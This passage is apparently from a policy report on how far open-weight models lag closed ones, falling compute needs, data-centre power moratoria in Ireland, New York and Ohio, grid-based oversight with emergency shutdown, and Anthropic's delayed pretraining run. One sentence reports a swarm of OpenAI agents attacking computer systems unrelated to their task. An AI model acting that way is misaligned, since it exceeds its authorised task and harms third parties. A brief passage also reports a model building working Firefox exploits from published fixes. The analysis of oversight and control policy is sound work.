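Agents use tokens quickly, but an attacker with a few weeks and a small amount of hardware can still run many attempts without a hyperscaler. AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens per attempt to break into a simulated company network. At 40 percent of peak speed, the two H200 servers could run a thousand attempts of that length with Kimi K3.1 Pro in about 19 days. It would probably take longer in practice, since chips often run below that rate when they generate text.

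Most people who use large open models rent them from a host such as Fireworks. A host can refuse a customer, just as Anthropic can, but the customer can get the same model from another host. Competition also keeps prices down. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open model from June 2026, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

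### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Whether an open model can replace a closed one depends on how good it is. Researchers usually express the difference as a lag:

lag = date of the open model − date when a closed model first reached the same score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a score meant to make models from different years comparable. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

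Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. On its cybersecurity version, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, just below GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April, while the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

Others have measured the lag differently. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index from Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from the research group METR. AISI tested models on hacking. In its most recent test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's model did about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June.

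| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Epoch AI | Models that fit on one RTX 5090 | 6 to 12 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, since January | 4 months on average |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | General index | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
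| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General index | 3 months |
| December 2026 | AISI | Hacking, new tests | About 5 months |

The figure for gaming cards is the oldest, but it seems to have held into 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, scored 145 on Epoch AI's general index. It is the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that needs 17.5 GB of memory at 4 bits. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 ten months earlier. The scores have a margin of error of several points, so the ten-month gap is approximate.

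These lags are measured from a closed model's public release, but its developer may have had it for much longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. The leading companies' technical lead is therefore longer than the lags in the table. The lag from public release is still the relevant measure for someone who has lost access to a closed model.

It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI estimated the lag in hacking at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and in December it judged that the gap had broadly held. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took 8.5 months to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to catch up with Claude Opus 4.5, which they think began the era of useful agents. They believe the catch-up time halves with each era, but they have data from only three eras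 and chose the tests themselves. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose slightly over roughly the same period. A single release can also change the result a lot. yaroslavvb found the widest gap, almost ten months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, put the narrowest gap at January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

### Why test scores may make the lag look shorter

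A developer can raise a model's score on a public test without improving its other abilities much. The developer builds practice tasks that closely resemble the test, has the model attempt them many times, and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Closed developers can do this too, but if open developers do it more, test scores will overstate their models' abilities by more, and their lag behind closed models will look shorter than it is.

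The most direct evidence is the LessWrong analysis of 17 tests, eight of them private so that developers cannot train on the questions. Open models were about 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The four-month difference might come from tuning to the public tests, but the private tests may also cover skills at which open models are weaker.

Kimi K3.1 Pro looks better on some tests than in use. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 percent. But 问舟 reported that the model came thirteenth on Agent Arena, though first among open models. Agent Arena ranks models by how well they do in real users' sessions, including whether users praise the work or complain, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's rank is based on more than 17,500 sessions.

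Open models also trailed the best closed models in other trials. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles and building data tools. Mantell and Stewart report that the open models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which the best closed models did well. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it, though Kimi K3 may score higher on the tests they chose. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

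The measured lag depends on the choice of test, even without any tuning. In Epoch AI's comparison, Gemma 3 27B was about a year behind the closed models on graduate-level science questions but less than five months behind on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. For someone who needs a replacement for a closed model, half a year is probably a safer estimate of the lag than three months.

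### Less compute for the same ability

Open models can follow so closely partly because the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. Developers find better training data, designs that do fewer operations per token (such as mixtures of experts), and better ways of training on graded tasks. Many also distil stronger models. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute in each training run show the effect:

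| Model | Released | Training operations | General index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (open) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

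DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scored 20 points higher. The updated R1, released three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched it with about an eighth of the compute. The figures for closed models are rough, and Epoch AI calls the one for GPT-5 speculative. The compute figures also leave out failed experiments and the compute behind any model whose outputs the developer copied, so they somewhat understate the compute the newer models required.

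A fivefold fall in the 2.7 years between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 is a factor of about 1.8 per year. The true rate must be higher, because DeepSeek-V3.2 is a much better model than GPT-4. The rate gives a rough upper limit on how long a shortage of compute can keep a developer from a fixed ability:

years of delay = log(compute needed today / compute available) / log(yearly fall in need × yearly growth in supply).

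A developer that has a tenth of the compute it needs and can't get any more would have to wait at most log 10 / log 1.8 ≈ 3.9 years. If its supply instead grows by half each year, the wait falls to log 10 / log 2.7 ≈ 2.3 years.

Falling compute requirements also weaken any control with a fixed threshold. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, a foreign data centre can provide about 750 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in less than four months. Kimi K2.5 scored only two points below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. A developer would need more chips for experiments, but the limit no longer rules out training a very good model.

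The hardware needed to run a model of a given ability has shrunk even faster. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Storing that many parameters at 4 bits each would take 900 GB. Gemma 3 27B needs 13.5 GB at the same precision, and it scored 43 percent on the graduate-level science questions where GPT-4 had scored 31 percent. The memory needed to match GPT-4 on that test therefore fell at least 67-fold in 21 months.

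### Delay, not denial

Critics of withholding conclude that refusing access to a model delays access to its abilities but seldom prevents it. Someone who couldn't get Claude Opus 4.5 when it came out in November 2025 could download GLM-5.2 the following June, and GLM-5.2 got just as far in AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The better closed models had improved by then, but for someone who needed only what Opus 4.5 could do, the delay was seven months.

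The argument assumes that somebody will keep publishing good weights, and only a few companies can afford to train them. Some already publish less than they did. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but offers Muse Spark, from April 2026, only through an API. Alibaba does the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, though an American ban would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. Chip shortages could matter more. EconoTimes thought Moonshot might take a year between major models instead of six months, in which case export controls on Chinese developers would also delay people around the world who use their models.

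Supporters of withholding can still argue, as Heim and colleagues do, that the developers with the most compute will stay ahead. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open ones are always catching up. A government that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro also still needs the data centres to serve 100 million citizens, or to run a million agents on military research.

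Neither a lead nor greater scale prevents harms that a single capable copy can cause. In October 2026 Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out from the fixes what the flaws were and how to exploit them. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, each requiring only one click from the victim. Each attack cost about $1,000, which is too little for any plausible limit on compute to prevent.

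Withholding can give defenders time to prepare for such harms. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a preparation period. Defenders who can use the best closed model can find and repair flaws in their own software before an unguarded model of the same ability becomes available to everyone. This requires that defenders have access while attackers don't, which is an argument for giving new models to software maintainers and security firms before the general public. That the delay is temporary matters little, because an attacker who gets such a model six months later can't exploit a flaw that defenders have already repaired everywhere.

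But the repairs have to reach users' machines, and the Firefox test shows that publishing a fix can reveal to attackers where the flaw is. Six months is ample for a browser that updates itself, but may be far too short for a hospital scanner or factory controller that nobody has updated in years. The owners of such equipment gain little from a delay unless someone uses it to replace or disconnect the equipment.

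## Limits on electricity and data centre construction

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model no longer needs its developer, but still needs electricity to run it. Grid operators have refused to connect large data centres, and governments have refused them permits, mainly because of worries about blackouts, electricity bills and water. These decisions are the best available evidence of what withholding electricity would do, although the officials and voters responsible were not trying to stop the spread of AI.

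### From one chip to all of them

Nvidia's H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network equipment and the cooling also need power, so Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to estimate what the whole facility needs. For one H100 that gives

0.7 kilowatts × 2.5 = 1.75 kilowatts,

about as much as a portable heater left on day and night. A thousand kilowatts make a megawatt, and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt.

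| Equipment | Power, including cooling |
|---|---|
| One H100 | 1.75 kilowatts |
| Two servers of eight H200s, enough for one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 28 kilowatts |
| One rack of 72 Blackwell chips | About 170 kilowatts |
| 20,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in ten weeks | 35 megawatts |
| The New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic | About 1.2 gigawatts |
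| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | About 30 gigawatts |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first. The site's computing equipment alone can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach more than twice that in 2028. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

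In January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total at over 10 gigawatts, much lower than the 29.6 gigawatts that Business Today (2026) reported from a Stanford study. The difference is mostly overhead, since the higher total includes 11.8 gigawatts for the chips themselves and the rest for everything around them. That total is about the peak demand of New York State, but it assumes that every chip sold is running at full power at the same moment, so actual consumption is lower.

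The amount of computing power that one gigawatt supports depends on the age of the chips. For H100s it is

1,000,000 kilowatts / 1.75 kilowatts ≈ 570,000 chips.

Newer chips do more computation with the same power. Quartz (2026) puts the power draw of one rack of Nvidia's training chips at 120 to 140 kilowatts. Each Blackwell chip equals about 2.25 H100s by its export-control score, so a rack of 72 equals 162 H100s. If the rack draws 130 kilowatts and cooling adds 30 percent, each H100-equivalent takes 1.04 kilowatts, and a gigawatt supports about 960,000. Colossus 2 has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents on about 1.3 gigawatts, or around 850,000 per gigawatt. For a new site, 900,000 per gigawatt is a reasonable round number. At 40 percent of peak speed, 900,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in less than two days.

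The total power that AI chips need has grown a lot since the end of 2025. The 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make in 2026 would need around 24 gigawatts, even at Blackwell's efficiency, so all the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 could need more than 50 gigawatts.

### A shortage is different from a refusal

A company that wants to connect a large data centre to the grid applies to the grid operator, which studies whether the local lines and power stations can carry the load. If they can't, the company has to wait until someone builds more. New substations need large transformers and new gas plants need turbines, and manufacturers build both to order, often with long waiting lists. The resulting delay slows AI unintentionally and ends once the equipment arrives.

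An authority deliberately withholds power when it turns down a data centre that the grid could supply, or sets conditions that the developer cannot or will not meet. In practice, this is hard to separate from a power shortage, because authorities usually refuse connections where power is already short.

Companies have a strong reason to get round either obstacle, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. An H100, including overhead, uses about 15,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $1,500 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip itself costs tens of thousands of dollars. If running a private gas plant doubled the price of power, the owner would still lose far less by paying it than by leaving the chip idle.

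Refusing a data centre in one place reduces the world's AI compute only if the chips can't be powered somewhere else. As long as the memory shortage keeps chips scarcer than sites with power to run them, a rack that can't go to Dublin will go to another city, leaving the total unchanged.

### The pause around Dublin

In November 2021 the Irish energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), restricted new data centre connections but decided against an explicit moratorium. It told grid operators to consider each proposed centre's location, whether it could generate its own power, and whether it could cut its demand when asked. EirGrid, the state-owned company that runs the national grid, considered the Dublin area too constrained for more data centres. In January 2022 it confirmed that it would not connect new ones there for the foreseeable future, according to the public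 broadcaster RTÉ, though those already in the pipeline could go ahead.

The motive was fear of blackouts. Over twelve months, EirGrid had issued seven warnings of tight supply. The Irish Times (2024) reported that in each of the four years to 2021, data centres had added as much demand as 140,000 households.

The pause stopped projects that were already planned. EirGrid was considering just under 30 applications when the rules came out and closed most of them, according to The Irish Times' *EirGrid halts talks with potential data centres over electricity curbs*. Data Center Dynamics reported that Interxion, a data centre company, put a $300 million expansion in Dublin on hold.

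Some developers looked for sites elsewhere in Ireland. Business Post's *Dublin ban sees 21 new data centres planned outside city* shows how quickly they drew up plans, but they seem to have built few of them, since Dublin still had 97 percent of the country's data centres according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026). An industry group said that big projects were going to other European countries. It was lobbying against the restrictions at the time, but Duggan (2025), in *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers*, also reported that investment in new Irish sites had largely stopped.

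Other companies sought gas connections so that they could power data centres from gas plants on site, according to Data Center Dynamics. This became harder in 2022, when new gas connections stopped too. The authorities could enforce the refusal because they controlled both the electricity and gas networks.

Even so, Irish data centres used more electricity every year, according to the official statistics office, the CSO:

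| Year | Electricity used by data centres (gigawatt-hours) | Growth on the year before | Share of national consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,030 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

Consumption nearly doubled during the pause because existing centres filled up and approved ones opened. Growth slowed from 2023, about when a freeze on new connections should begin to affect consumption. If growth had stayed at 31 percent a year, data centres would have used about 11,800 gigawatt-hours in 2025, some 4,100 more than they did. That difference averages less than half a gigawatt over the year. It is a generous estimate of what the pause prevented, since such fast growth might have slowed anyway, and much of the missing demand would have been for ordinary cloud services.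 Even so, it is less than 2 percent of the power that the world's AI chips would need.

### The rules that replaced it

The CRU reopened connections on 12 December 2025, on condition that new data centres provide their own power. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) sets out the classes, which depend on the maximum power a site may draw from the grid, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA). One MVA is roughly a megawatt.

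Sites below 1 MVA are exempt from the new requirements. Larger sites must have generators or batteries that can cover their full demand, even after capacity is deducted for times when the equipment is unavailable. From 10 MVA upwards, this equipment normally needs its own grid connection and meter, and the data centre can't run at full power until the equipment is working. All sites of 1 MVA or more also have six years to match at least 80 percent of their yearly consumption with new Irish renewable electricity. If a site falls short, the grid operator can reduce how much power it may draw.

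A developer can't avoid the thresholds by splitting a project into small applications, because the operators add the applications together. Matheson notes that the CRU also confirmed that off-grid data centres running mostly on their own fossil-fuel plants are against national policy.

The new rules make it more expensive to build in Ireland, but the government wants more data centres, and in January 2026 it published a plan to encourage them near renewable power. Few developers can have completed a project under these rules yet, so it is too early to tell how many will accept the terms.

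### New York's pause and the local bans

New York has the broadest American moratorium of 2026. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which pauses discretionary state environmental permits for any data centre able to use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until a state agency has studied how such sites affect the grid, water supply, air quality and nearby communities. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026), Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. It exempts centres used mainly for purposes such as manufacturing, medical care and education.

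According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the legislature passed a stricter bill in June that would have paused new data centres of 20 megawatts or more for one year. Under the enacted threshold of 50 megawatts, a new site just below the limit could still hold about 45,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a large training run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

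Developers had asked to connect much more than that. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that the state's connection queue stood at nearly 12 gigawatts in May. If filled with new chips, 12 gigawatts of data centres would hold about 11 million H100-equivalents, more than half the world's total at the end of 2025. However, a place in the queue costs far less than a data centre, and developers often apply for sites they never build.

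New York's moratorium stopped much less development than the queue suggests. Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, pointed out how little of the industry was there to begin with. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion, about 1.5 percent of the $600 billion to $700 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were expected to invest in 2026.

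It is not yet clear whether the developers will wait or build in another state. Generating their own power probably won't help them as it might have in Dublin, because New York is withholding permits for the data centre itself, wherever its electricity comes from.

Maine nearly acted first. Its legislature passed a moratorium on data centres above 20 megawatts, but the governor vetoed it in April because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government.

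Voters went further on 3 November, when they voted on 41 local measures on data centres in ten states. This was the largest wave of such votes on record, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). All but one of the results went against data centres, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. The Ohio bans are stricter than New York's pause, but each covers only one community. A developer turned away from Piqua can try another town, and the state's 200 or more existing data centres can keep operating.

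### Grid connections as a safety measure

Some people concerned about AI safety want very large data centres to meet certain conditions before they can connect to the grid. The owner would have to disclose who the main customers were and whether they would train or run frontier models there, and independent auditors would check the answers. The connection could also depend on security standards and a tested way of shutting the site down in an emergency. A separate agency could certify the site so that grid engineers wouldn't have to judge AI models. Electrical inspectors already play a similar role when they approve a new building before the utility connects it.

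The idea has practical advantages. A gigawatt site is visible from space, needs permits and can't move once built. There is also a precedent for treating some kinds of computing differently. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's power company, puts cryptocurrency mining of 50 kilowatts or more in a separate category, and can charge customers differently if it finds them mining on a connection meant for another purpose. The Irish rule against splitting projects could be copied directly.

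Disclosure would be useful even without the other conditions, because governments know little about who uses their electricity. Data centres take almost a quarter of Ireland's supply, but its electricity records don't classify them separately, so the Central Statistics Office has to find them by searching for the names of known operators and looking into customers with very high consumption. A complete list of data centres still wouldn't show what runs inside them. Meter readings can't reveal whether a data centre is training a model or recommending videos, so the auditors would need access to the operator's records.

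Grid rules would miss small deployments. Epoch AI finds sites below 100 megawatts harder to track, and a rule could require those sites to register. But one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs only about 28 kilowatts, so more than 30 copies would fit under Ireland's 1 MVA exemption. A threshold low enough to cover a single copy would also cover a great many ordinary businesses. Grid rules could therefore apply to frontier training and to services for millions of people, but hardly at all to a criminal group running an open-weight model.

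Emergency shutdown is difficult because data centres have backup generators to keep them running when the grid fails. Ireland already has a version of emergency shutdown for supply emergencies. Grid operators can order some data centres to reduce their demand, and those that don't comply in time may be first in line for disconnection. The new Irish rules may make shutdown harder, because sites between 1 and 10 MVA will usually have enough generation behind their own meter to cover their full demand. A shutdown order would also have to cover the generators and their fuel, and somebody would have to go to the site to enforce it.

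A shutdown would also affect people who have nothing to do with the dangerous system. The same cloud data centre may serve hospitals and banks. If a gigawatt of demand disappears from the grid without warning, the imbalance can disturb supply to everyone else. Operators could reduce both risks by listing in advance which work can stop and by rehearsing a gradual shutdown. A training run would be among the easiest work to interrupt, since developers save their progress regularly and can resume later.

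Data centre owners who face conditions in one place can build their next site elsewhere. State rules are the easiest to avoid. A national rule in the United States would be much more effective, because most new AI compute is installed there. It would also put American developers at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, who, according to McGuire, already have at least as good a supply of electricity. Avoiding that disadvantage would take an international agreement.

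### Less compute, or the same compute elsewhere

No evidence so far shows that any of these measures has reduced the world's AI compute. The computing power sold each quarter was still doubling every nine months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The Dublin pause probably moved some data centres abroad and stopped others from being built, but even on the generous estimate above, it held back less than half a gigawatt.

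Sales figures can't settle the question, because they include chips as soon as customers buy them, whether or not the chips have power. The American measures are also too recent to judge. The largest AI data centres take up to two years to build, so many of the projects that New York paused in July 2026 would not have opened before 2028. Nobody has published how much capacity the November votes blocked, or how much of it moved to another site.

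If refusals spread to the states where most construction now happens, power could replace memory as the tightest limit on AI. Finished chips would then pile up in warehouses because there would be nowhere to run them. The price of renting chips in working data centres would rise, while the price of buying chips would fall.

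## Anthropic's delayed training run and the supply of research work

A developer can also choose not to use the chips, power and data centre it has. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict raw text. Amodei also said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Anthropic withheld its own effort voluntarily, so the case tests how much AI progress depends on any one piece of a developer's work.

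### What stopped and what continued

Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before it trained another generation of models. Security here mainly means protecting the weights from theft, and alignment is how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

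Amodei (2026) had set out the broader case two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. He was also worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He argued that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

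Most of Anthropic's research carried on. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, cites a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Customers kept access to every existing model. But Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier in the year.

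Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, so investors don't seem to have expected much damage.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given anything up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, because training schedules are secret. Another commenter replied that if the pause were a sham, an employee would probably expose it.

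### Why six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the estimate from the group's model is probably slightly too low.

The group's model simulates AI research. It uses the work of people and AI systems, and the compute available for experiments, to calculate how fast methods improve. Better methods and larger training runs produce more capable AI, which then does more of the research. The forecasters can run the simulation with and without a measure, under many assumptions, and compare the dates at which AI reaches a given level. The difference between the dates depends on which inputs the measure removes and for how long. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean,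 2026), another article from the project, lists the main inputs as training compute, experiment compute, human labour and automated labour. Delaying one pretraining run removes some training compute for six weeks.

That run uses a small part of the compute that goes to research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development and $2 billion to serving users. The final training runs of the models it released cost less than $1 billion, and the rest of the research money went to experiments and other development work. If Anthropic's spending is similar, delaying the run leaves at least four-fifths of its research compute unaffected.

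During the delay, Anthropic can also use the chips reserved for the run to do experiments or to further train models it already has. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, argued in *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* that plentiful AI labour could considerably speed up "post-training enhancements" without much more compute for experiments. Post-training enhancements are improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools and instructions.

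The postponed run will also be better. By January the researchers will have had six more weeks to improve their methods, and they will probably have more chips. If Anthropic's compute doubles every nine months, as the industry's sales have, it grows by about 11 percent in six weeks.

Two or three days is 5 to 7 percent of six weeks, so the estimate implies that Anthropic will recover nearly all the lost time. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "far from all". But Amodei probably means the date of the next Claude model, while Lifland means the date at which AI becomes dangerous, which depends on years of research at several companies. Amodei knows Anthropic's plans, but has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large. Both could still be right if the next model comes out more than a month later than it would have without the delay.

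The delay could also limit the spread of AI if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal. That improvement may do more to keep the next model from rivals than any postponement could. The length of the delay is a poor measure of this benefit, and so far nobody outside the company can say how much its security has improved.

### A wait after every model

Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps to it while AI takes over AI research. The wait applies to every new frontier model rather than to a single training run, and each model that reaches the research department late slightly delays its successor.

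Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effect of both versions on two milestones, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people:

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
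|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The effect is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, as Gould and Bostock point out. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. Even if research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

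None of these figures comes near the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Larsen and Dean think a cap on compute could achieve it. They propose that a company use no more than 15 percent of its compute for research that makes AI more capable, and they estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI by AI) by about a year. In their illustrative example, a company initially uses 64 percent of its compute for such research and 19 percent to serve customers. It would have to cut the research share by more than three-quarters.

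Someone has to check that companies comply with a cap, so Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and let an independent auditor verify the totals. Logs like these would also show whether Anthropic's delay was real. Sorting the jobs is difficult, because an experiment on making a model more honest may also make it more useful. Larsen and Dean would count a job towards the cap if it improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety.

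In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps, which slow research immediately, but would ideally combine them with waits, whose benefits last longer.

A company that cuts capability research also has to decide what to do with the chips this frees. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. In one case, Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers this to 51 percent, and the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody knows. But the comparison is a useful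 warning that slowing down makes a company safer only if it uses the time and chips to reduce risk.

### Whether AI labour can replace compute

AI now does a growing share of research work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this has sped up the company, using 11 weeks of research into internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

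The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

The doubling matters because AI systems now supply some of Anthropic's research labour alongside its staff. If AI labour can also substitute for scarce chips, a shortage of compute will limit a developer less and less. Otherwise, thousands of AI researchers will have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

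Economists measure how well one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, a company uses σ percent more compute per worker. With an elasticity near zero, the company keeps the same proportions at any price, as a taxi firm keeps one driver per car. A standard formula for output, with equal weights on the two inputs, is

output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

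Set labour, compute and output all to 1 at the start. Then let labour rise tenfold while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output becomes

1 / (½ × 1/10 + ½) = 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8.

At an elasticity of 1, the formula turns into the square root of labour times compute, which gives √10 ≈ 3.2. Higher elasticities make labour more useful:

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Upper limit with compute fixed |
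|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

Below 1, there is a ceiling that no amount of labour can break through. Above 1, labour could in principle replace compute altogether.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected estimates of staff, wages and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies' mix of compute and researchers shifted with relative prices. Their first calculation gave an elasticity of about 2.6, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes.

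Their second calculation gave roughly zero. It assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so it counted how many of these a company could run rather than its total compute. Because frontier models had grown so fast, each such experiment used far more compute in 2024 than in 2014. The two results lead to opposite forecasts, and the data cover only four companies, with much of the data estimated.

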